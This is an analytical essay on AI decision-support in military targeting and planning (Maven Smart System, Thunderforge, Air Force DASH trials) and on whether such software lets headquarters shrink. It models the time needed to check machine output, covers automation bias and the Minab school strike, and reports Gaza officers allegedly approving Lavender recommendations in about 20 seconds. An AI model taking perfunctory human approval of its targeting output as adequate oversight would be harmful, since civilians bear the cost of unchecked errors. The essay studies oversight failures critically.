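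The proper comparison is between the same person's performance with and without the software, over a whole shift and on real targets. On average, people often do better with it. It improved the pathologists' estimates and the face-matchers' scores, although it misled both groups when it was wrong.

An average error rate can hide a change in the kind of error. Analysts working separately make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. If a model mistakes a type of fuel truck for a launcher, it will do so everywhere the truck appears, and every reviewer who trusts the label will repeat the mistake. Speed makes this worse, because a fault that once affected three targets before anyone noticed might now affect fifty. Human error is a good reason to give analysts software, but they still need to check its output.

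### What improves checking

A small cell has the resources to use several remedies, but the evidence for most of them is limited and comes mainly from outside the military.

#### Seeded false targets

A headquarters can insert targets that it knows to be false and count how many the reviewers accept. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a similar, untested design requirement for software that sorts security alerts. The software would occasionally force the operator to review a sample of cases, so that they stay practised and do not slip into approving everything.

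In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, but an obvious error seems to sharpen people's attention only briefly. If the same holds for targeting, a headquarters would need to seed false targets often.

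Seeding is probably more valuable as a measurement. If reviewers accept 4 of 20 seeded targets, their estimated acceptance rate for false flags is 20 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 6 to 44 percent. Pooling several weeks of results would narrow that range. At the 45 seconds per target that Bloomberg reported for one officer, reviewing 20 seeded targets would take 15 minutes of one reviewer's time. The software must remove the seeded targets before any order reaches a launcher.

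#### A second reader and a first answer

In theory, a second independent reader is the most powerful remedy. If each reader accepts 10 percent of the false flags and a strike needs both to agree, only 1 percent get through, which reduces the false targets in the example from 20 to two. If each reader accepts half, the number falls from 99 to about 50. A second reader also takes more staff time and causes some real targets to be missed. If each reader wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true flags, one reader keeps 81 of the 90 and two keep 73.

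These figures hold only if the readers make unrelated mistakes. Two people who look at the same box with the same label tend to go wrong on the same cases, especially if the second can see that the first has accepted. Even the order of a list can influence an expert. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's ranking of possible fingerprint matches, and examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

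Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer can make their checks more independent without adding staff. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found steep drops in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces such overreliance. However, people in the face-matching and pathology experiments still followed some wrong advice after deciding first. A version for MSS might draw the box but hide the label until the analyst has named the object. This would keep the time saved by automatic searching and add only a few seconds per target.

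#### Reasons, explanations and displayed uncertainty

Requiring reviewers to write a reason should slow down reflexive clicking, but no one has measured its effect on targeting errors, and people under pressure may well paste the same sentence every time. There is slightly more evidence for better displays. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of an AI agent's steps, and that a redesigned display helped them find errors faster. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

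Telling people how well a system has been tested affects how much some of them rely on it. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. For the matched members of the public, the rates were almost identical (11.7 and 11.4 percent). These descriptions applied to the source in general. A warning that a specific identification is uncertain would be more useful to a reviewer, as long as the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

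General warnings about AI error help less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of coloured cells with an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. People who were warned got 32 percent of these cases wrong, compared with 35 percent for those who weren't warned and 4 percent for those working without AI. The warning seemed to help more in a later phase, when the error rate was 15 percent with a warning and 24 percent without.

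#### Training and expertise

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training to reduce automation bias could be effective. They do, but the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides training and were not randomly assigned to it. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most ready to follow its advice, which is a reason for caution about short courses. The eight-hour MSS operator course that the Army is developing could conceivably leave some soldiers with that level of background.

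Knowing the task seems to help people catch a machine's errors more than familiarity with the tool does. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and finding defects in code was associated with programming skill, not practice with AI agents. This matters when deciding which posts to cut. An imagery analyst who has spent years looking at launchers may appear redundant once software can find them, but is probably the person most likely to notice when the software has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher.

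A headquarters could check whether review is becoming less careful by using records that its software may already keep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This pattern may mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that they have become quicker at a familiar job, and seeded targets could distinguish the two. The paper also recommends rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, spreading long watches over several shifts, and not assigning review to anyone who benefits from an approval. Each of these measures needs spare staff, which a cell cut to the minimum would not have.

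## Smaller planning staffs and the checking of machine-written plans

An analyst can check a yellow box in MSS against the picture beneath it, but an officer has no such picture for checking a machine-written plan, because the plan describes things that haven't happened yet. This matters for staff cuts because most people in a large headquarters plan and coordinate rather than find targets, as in the air operations centre of 2003. Any large cut would therefore have to come mainly from planners and coordinators.

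A planning staff turns a commander's aims into orders. US staffs usually begin with mission analysis, in which they work out what the task requires. They then draft several courses of action (alternative plans), compare them, and write up the one the commander chooses. The final order can be very long because it covers routes, timings, fuel, ammunition, communications and much else.

### What it costs to check a plan

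Much of what can go wrong with a plan comes from its assumptions, for example that a bridge will carry loaded trucks or that the enemy's air defences have not moved since yesterday. A plan may leave many of these unstated, so a reviewer has to find them before checking them. Checking one may mean phoning a unit.

If software drafts three plans in four minutes, and each plan has thirty assumptions that take two minutes each to verify, the review takes 3 × 30 × 2 = 180 minutes, or three person-hours. Doubling the drafting speed would shorten the total drafting and review time by about 1 percent.

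The review could be shorter because alternative plans for the same mission usually overlap. If all three plans share 20 of their 30 assumptions, staff have only 50 different assumptions to check, which takes 100 minutes. Staff could also choose one plan first and spend an hour checking only that, but they would then have compared the three using unverified claims.

The check could also take much longer, because two minutes is enough to look up a fact but probably not to discover an unstated assumption. Assumptions that are reasonable on their own can also conflict, as when two units both count on the same trucks. Thirty assumptions form 435 pairs, and no staff will go through them one by one. Experienced planners manage because they know which pairs tend to conflict.

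If each of a plan's thirty assumptions is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all thirty are right in only 55 percent of plans. Many wrong assumptions do little harm, but a reviewer has to find them to know which ones matter.

Officers who write a plan over several hours also get assumptions wrong, but they check part of the plan as they go, because whoever schedules the trucks has to ask whether any are available. Reviewers can also ask them later why they chose a route. When a machine writes the plan, the staff may start the review without having checked any of it or knowing why a route was chosen.

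### Ammunition resupply

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine how a decision-support system might help with two planning processes. The systems they propose do not exist, so they project the benefits by analogy with MSS and parcel companies.

To keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, staff first forecast demand from the planned targets and the enemy's situation. They then collect reports of what each unit holds and expects to need over the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff check them, find out what the depots have, and write an order. Finally, they find trucks and safe routes for the deliveries and get agreement from the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross. Staff do much of this by voice, email and chat.

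MSS already holds the planned targets. If it also held data on current stocks, transport and road conditions, it could keep a draft order constantly up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call this a promising opportunity for another "20 doing the work of 2,000", but they don't say how many people do the work now or how many would remain.

They write that the time saved could go to a faster response or to reviewing plans and exploring alternatives. They predict that staff will concentrate on reviewing, but immediately afterwards write that "manpower no longer required for review and coordination" can move to other roles. This may only be loose wording, but an official looking for posts to cut could easily take it literally.

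Some errors would also be hard for a reviewer to see. If a battery's stock report is a day old, the software may produce an order that looks correct but sends shells to the wrong unit. The most reliable check is to call the battery, which is the kind of work the software is supposed to eliminate.

Some logistics staffs are already trying such tools in wartime. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts built dozens of AI applications alongside US Transportation Command staff during the war with Iran.

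### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The other process is much larger. An air operations centre takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of flying. It starts a new cycle every day and has up to five in progress at once, according to *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson.

| Stage | Hours before flying | What staff produce | What software would do |
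|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | The air commander's directive | Outside the case study |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | One prioritised target list | Keep all target data in one system |
| Weapon choice and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan matching targets, weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers | Gather the information and draw up the schedule |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and its instructions | Write most of the documents |

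One of the CSET researchers saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to bring forward a few dozen targets his staff had already developed. Each change affects tankers, escorts and other missions, and planners rarely have time to work through the consequences, which software could do quickly.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few, including review and revision. Their estimate is one of the few published ones that explicitly allow time for checking. They also write that software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but the 60-hour total counts overlapping stages twice, and the elapsed time for those steps is 48 hours.

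They expect staff savings at every stage they study, again without giving numbers. Their evidence that the cycle is understaffed is the majors' thesis, which models a war with 600 sorties a day. In the model, the team that writes the order and one of the teams that build the master plan sometimes need twice their allotted staff. But Conner and colleagues describe their person-hour figures as notional and reliable only as orders of magnitude. The thesis is decent evidence that planners are overloaded at certain hours, but it can't show how many planners a headquarters could spare.

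It is more useful on review. The workload peaks at or just before the main deadlines, when people also need to check what they are about to release. Lawyers, officers from the other commands and senior planners examine the draft target list in three meetings within about four hours. The majors call these meetings largely redundant, and some may be, but a lawyer and an army planner look for different mistakes, so going over the same list twice can be worthwhile.

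The order then gets a final check in the two hours before its release, which leaves 12 seconds of clock time for each of 600 sorties. The old process therefore didn't leave time for a full review at the end and relied on people catching most errors earlier. Software that reduced the workload before each deadline would help most if the same people stayed to use the time saved.

#### Schedules and the data behind them

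The researchers limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of the orders that allies may see. Conventional algorithms, like those parcel companies use, would do the scheduling. Experienced people would still choose weapons and plan each mission's tactics, because the researchers doubt that software could do this reliably.

Unlike a language model, a conventional scheduler can guarantee that no aircraft is in two places at once, provided its data are correct. This makes the schedule easier to check, because reviewers could then concentrate on the data and on whether the missions make sense.

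Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also find that access to data is the main obstacle. They describe a target that requires four cruise missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two available pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. But unless the system contains the pilots' qualifications, somebody has to ask the squadron whether the pilots may fire that missile. The information exists, often in a local spreadsheet whose owner is afraid that others will misuse it or find errors in it.

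The Pentagon has been trying to fix this for twenty years. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to enforce data sharing. The department has since renamed the office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Better data would improve review. Commands now keep separate copies of target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, so a planner with an old copy may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list. A shared record would remove this risk, but adding reviewers who work from the same old copy would not.

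But a shared record can also spread one error everywhere. Besides automation bias, the researchers warn of weaker critical thinking among people who hand their reasoning to software, and of training data that don't match the battlefield. They add that operators generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that a system can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

### Thunderforge

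Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, had chosen Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge. Thunderforge's first users were the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Its intended uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre (DefenseScoop, 2025).

Several AI agents, each acting as a digital staff officer, criticise a plan and flag weaknesses that people have missed. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. This may be one of the best uses of AI in planning, because catching a flaw can save lives and a mistaken objection takes up only a few minutes. People still have to judge each objection, though.

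Thunderforge is also meant to generate options, which is riskier. Goodman, who leads the programme, warned IEEE Spectrum that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Anyone with a map would catch that mistake, but it would take someone who knows the ship to notice a route through water slightly too shallow for it.

The main claim of time saved appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook. It reports that a "leading defense research organization" tested planning teams, and that teams with AI completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary doesn't name the organisation or give the number of teams.

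Scale AI, in its advertisement for the eBook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the 36 percent figure to "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes a third of the total time, saving 36 percent of it saves 12 percent overall.

Still, timing a team until it finishes is much better than timing software until it produces a draft, because the measured time includes any checking the team did. The figure is also modest, which makes it easier to believe than most. Even if it held for every step and staff needs fell in proportion, the work of 100 people would still take 64, far more than a tenth or a hundredth of the original staff.

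### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, people and software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which works out to about 400 times as many per minute.

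The comparison leaves out the time spent checking. If an expert needs two minutes to judge each course of action, the staff have three checked after 22 minutes, and the users of the software have ten checked after about 20. With checking included, the software is less than four times as fast. This is still a very useful gain, but it depends almost entirely on how quickly people can check.

The errors in that experiment were not easy to see, either. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said some of the machine's plans were not viable. One of his examples, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A reviewer who didn't check the forecast could find nothing wrong with the weapon, aircraft or target.

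The Air Force's account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. The two accounts are compatible because people's plans also contained errors. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

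Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Checking one company's output at two minutes per solution would take 200 person-hours. Staff would instead ask the software to rank the solutions and then read the top few, so the software would in effect reject nearly all the rest without human review.

#### When the machine's plans were better

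The third experiment is the best evidence for machine-written plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators considered 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 percent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. If these rates held in combat, a commander with no time to check a plan would be far more likely to get a viable one from the best AI tool than from people.

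The results may well not hold outside the experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the text for its software beforehand. The organisers also added weather by hand, as events such as airfield closures, so the 97 percent is weak evidence that the tool would avoid the earlier mistake with clouds.

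Neither account of the experiment gives the time evaluators needed to judge the plans. The evaluators must have examined the plans to arrive at 97 percent, and a commander would have to do the same to find the other 3 percent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The figure of less than a minute does not include the time someone must then spend building on them.

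Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace planners on its own. In the framework his team uses, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, so a staff that no longer spent any time on it would still have 12 steps to do.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested keeping the uses of AI narrow at first. People can then "have a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, he told the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. This seems right, but it limits staff reductions, because broad tasks often occupy the most planners.

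### Army trials and the language models in Maven

The Army's equivalent is COA-GPT, a research tool that generates and compares courses of action. Officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes its use in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from "days or hours to seconds", but it reports no measurements of planning or checking time. It leaves the effect of such tools on the roles of planning staffs to future research.

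MSS has had language-model tools in operational use for longer. According to CSIS, they answer questions about documents, suggest courses of action and let people build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Intent is much harder for a reviewer to check than a yellow box around a possible target, since staff may learn what the enemy intended only after acting on a guess.

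An anonymous official cited by Manson credited these models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS gives no method for the fivefold figure, and it is unclear whether either figure includes the time spent on checking.

If checking takes a fraction f of the total time and software makes everything else instantaneous, the process can become at most 1/f times as fast. A fivefold gain without shorter checks is therefore possible only if checking previously took no more than a fifth of the time. The combined fiftyfold gain would require checking to have taken no more than 2 percent of the time before computer vision was introduced.

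If analysis took 3 percent of people's time, as Drew Cukor estimated, eliminating all their other work would make them at most 33 times faster. If his estimate and the official's are both right, and speed means time per target, analysts must now spend at least a third less time analyzing each target. But the official may have meant targets per day, which could also rise because more people use the system.

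Checking also limits how much planning tools can speed up a staff. A staff that spends a quarter of its time checking can become at most four times as fast without checking less, however quickly the software writes. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that early results in the military services have in some cases not lived up to the hype.

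### Should headquarters be smaller?

A small staff has advantages even if its software is mediocre. People spend less time keeping each other informed, since a hundred people form 4,950 pairs and twenty form 190. Decisions also pass through fewer offices.

A smaller headquarters should be harder to hit, because a large one needs tents, vehicles, generators and radios that an enemy can find. Twenty people could work from a few vehicles and move often, but they would depend on data links that an enemy can detect or jam. A commander could get much of the same protection without cutting any posts by leaving most planners at a distant base.

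The best argument for cuts is that much of the current work is clerical. At almost every command they visited or spoke to, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco heard someone joke that Microsoft Office is the military's main weapon system. Several senior headquarters now brief directly from MSS instead of making slides. Copying numbers into PowerPoint seems unlikely to catch enough errors to justify the people who do it.

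The main argument against cuts is that they remove expertise. The officer who would object to using infrared weapons in cloud, or remember that a squadron's pilots lack a qualification, may have little to do on most days. In a staff of twenty, a generalist may do that job instead, and can phone an expert only after recognising a possible problem.

Junior officers also learn by doing the work that software would take over. Someone who has spent a year collecting stock reports knows which units exaggerate their needs, and someone who has built flying schedules knows when a tanker plan looks too tight. Cropsey's "intuition" comes from this kind of experience. A headquarters could have juniors write some plans by hand and compare them with the machine's, which would also keep the staff able to work when the software fails. But this takes time from officers who can teach, and a headquarters cut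 to the minimum has few of them.

None of the trials followed a staff for long enough to show how much these losses would matter. The example of three plans with thirty assumptions each does suggest that a small staff could run short of specialists' time. Twenty people on twelve-hour shifts have 240 person-hours a day, and reviewing ten such sets of plans would take only 30 of them. But if a third of the assumptions concern fuel and only one person understands fuel, that person would need ten hours of a twelve-hour shift to check them.

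## What combat use shows about review

To judge review in combat, outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they had and how often they made mistakes. Reports on Iran, Gaza, Somalia and Syria give some of this information, but not all three items for any one operation.

### The first thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March, US Central Command had hit 5,500, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000, or about 430 a day, which is less than half the first day's rate.

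Preparation probably explains much of the difference. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it up to date. Staff may have vetted many of the first day's targets months or years earlier, so dividing the minutes in that day by a thousand could understate the attention each target got.

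The preparation may still have been thin. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and by 11 March they had struck 8,900 targets between them. If that meant 5,000 hours of staff time, spread evenly over those targets, each got about 34 minutes. This is a rough estimate, because some targets emerged after the war began and others had years of older intelligence behind them.

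Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. Analysts had less time for these, but the information was probably fresher than in entries compiled years before. Nobody has published how many of the first thousand targets were old entries, late additions or detections made on the day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He didn't specify which processes he meant, so both claims can be true. Sifting intelligence in seconds would leave people more time to think. But if everything before the final decision takes seconds, an officer may approve a target that nobody has examined.

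A three-star commander usually gives that approval, according to The Washington Post. One officer approving a thousand targets would have 86 seconds for each if the work were all done on the day itself, or 12 minutes for each if it were spread over twenty ten-hour days beforehand.

Accounts of what the software contributed also differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Sources told The Washington Post that MSS suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A reviewer would expect to investigate a point of interest but could easily mistake a ranked target with exact coordinates for finished work.

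The number of reviewers is not public either, but it may have gone up. The Washington Post reported in March that the United States was "surging" analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. If so, the largest combat test of MSS so far led the military to add reviewers.

Review may have become harder later in the war. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told officials in Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Staff would then have had no earlier vetting to rely on. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

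### Tenfold or double

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before MSS, but it gives no baseline. The multiple may come from Manson's figures of fewer than 100 targets a day without the software and 1,000 with it.

Press reports in March put the first day of the Iran campaign at about twice the scale of the first day of the 2003 air campaign in Iraq. If that is right, a force without MSS managed the equivalent of about 500 targets in a day 23 years earlier, and the pre-MSS record would be half the Iran first-day total, not a tenth of it.

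The Air Force's statistics for 2003 also fit the lower multiple better. The Air Force counted 19,898 aimpoints in 30 days, or 663 a day. At two aimpoints per target, that is about 330 targets a day, compared with 430 in Iran. For 1,000 targets to be ten times the 2003 average, each target in 2003 would have needed between six and seven aimpoints. This is unlikely because most of those aimpoints were Iraqi forces in the field, which pilots often attacked one vehicle or position at a time. CSIS may be right about some smaller campaign between the two wars, but the claim is wrong about what was possible.

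A smaller increase in the number of targets leaves more time to review each one. If Drew Cukor's estimate that staff spent 3 percent of their time on analysis is right, a staff of the same size that now spent all its time on analysis would have about 33 times as many hours for it. Each target would get about three times as much attention as before if the number of targets grew tenfold, and about 17 times as much if it doubled. Even the claimed tenfold increase would therefore leave room for better review. But these assumptions are generous, and at least one target did not get the attention it needed on the first morning of the war.

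### The school in Minab

That morning, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave higher figures. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible and attributed the strike to outdated target coding at the DIA.

The building's history is unusually well documented:

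- In 2013, satellite images showed the building inside the compound of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

- In 2015 and early 2016, walls and separate entrances went up between the school and the base. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, as The Washington Post found.

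- In 2019, a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry.

- In 2026, Central Command created coordinates for the strike from outdated information, as Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, report.

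People familiar with the strike did not agree on what the building was supposed to be. One told The Washington Post that it was on the target list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the military had confused the two. Two Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked the target with Israeli forces, although Israeli intelligence had supplied many of the locations on the joint lists.

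The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the walls went up and two years after the play area appeared. If the date is right, the imagery already showed a separate compound, and the database entry was more out of date than the imagery. A reviewer might have caught the mistake without new intelligence by checking the imagery on file to see whether the building still belonged to the base. The imagery may have been too coarse to show this, or reviewers may never have opened it.

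#### The warnings

In July 2026 CNN reported that the military's own software had warned of the problem. According to The New Arab's account, three sources said that officials ignored alerts in the target-development platform telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but the finding never reached the database. According to CNN, senior commanders chose to bypass the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

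Other sources describe an overloaded staff. The New Arab reported that analysts could not update all the entries before the strikes began. A person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working inside Central Command. Three others said that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

All these sources are anonymous, and Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions about the warnings. It is also unclear from the accounts whether anyone carried out vetting, the optional second look by other agencies. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included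 vetting.

#### What a second look would have cost

An outdated target record is a good test of review capacity because it can look correct. The coordinates can be exact, the label can match the database, and specialists can choose a suitable weapon for the building described. Software can flag an old entry, but a reviewer has to check a recent image or ask someone who knows the place to find out what is there now. The target stays on the list unless the reviewer can get it removed.

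Buildings also do not move, so reviewers cannot say they lacked time because the target might leave. Suppose checking an old entry against a new image takes half an hour. Checking the first day's thousand targets would then take 500 person-hours. Twenty people on twelve-hour shifts could finish in just over two days, and could check a list of 5,000 in about ten and a half days. Even if the work took twice as long, a small team could have rechecked the first day's list in the weeks when planners were still adding to it.

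If one entry in fifty is out of date, the 500 person-hours spent rechecking 1,000 entries would uncover twenty bad targets, or one for every 25 hours of work. The other 980 checks would find nothing, so a commander in a hurry to supply targets might well see them as a waste and be tempted to skip the work. Skipped checks don't show up in the workload, so cutting staff to match the visible workload would remove the people who could do them.

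Adequate staffing alone would not have been enough in Minab. Someone had already noticed that the building had changed, but the observation was entered into a tool that targeting staff did not use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven's early work, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The shortage of skilled reviewers therefore began before MSS and can't be blamed on the staff savings its supporters claim.

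#### Whether the mistake needed AI

US officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake in wartime. Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian the same month that AI took the blame for a failure that began with a DIA database entry nobody had corrected after the building became a school. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* excerpts his article. The former defense official who spoke to The Washington Post also cautioned against assuming that MSS or generative AI was involved, and expected that the site had already been on a target list.

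The history of the database supports them. The DIA's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office criticised the programme in 2020. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A force without AI could have bombed the school from the same entry.

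Later reports give AI a larger role in the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements could be accurate, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended.

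Critics who blame AI may mean one of two things. The first is that an AI system chose or mislabelled the school, which no public evidence shows. The second is that AI let the command assemble targets faster than its staff could recheck them. Reports of overwhelmed analysts and bypassed warnings fit the second claim, but a commander trying to surprise an enemy might have hurried in the same way with paper lists. The account that Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, gave O'Connor seems about right. He said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchecked false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

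The case also supports adding more software. The surveillance tool detected the change and the targeting platform flagged the intelligence as old, but people failed to act on either. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for human review. Such a check would have had a good chance of working in Minab, where the play area had been visible for nine years. But it would also produce more warnings, and in February commanders had reportedly overridden the ones they already had.

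#### The Pentagon inquiry

The military opened a formal investigation in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. The interviews could establish who reviewed the target, how long they spent on it and who overrode the alerts, so the findings would probably be the best evidence about review from any recent war.

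The findings of the Pentagon's probe of the Iran school strike remain secret. In June, senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that top officials intended to hold the document until after the congressional elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). More than three weeks after the 3 November elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

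### Gaza

The most specific public claim about review time in combat comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous officers, said they spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

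Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 person-hours, which twenty people on twelve-hour shifts could finish in a day. At ten minutes each, the same team would need almost 26 days. If one name in ten were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and confirming that a target is male would remove only the women among them. If the officers described the practice accurately, they approved the software's recommendations with hardly any review.

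The Israeli military denied the account that six officers gave Abraham, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. This describes what analysts are required to do, whereas the officers described what analysts did in practice. The military gave no figures for how long an examination takes or how many recommendations analysts reject. Readers also cannot tell how typical the six officers were.

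Shereshevsky's experiment with Israeli personnel gives some reason for doubt, because participants were more reluctant to approve strikes recommended by software than strikes recommended by an intelligence officer. But they were in a study and did not have to get through a list of thousands of names.

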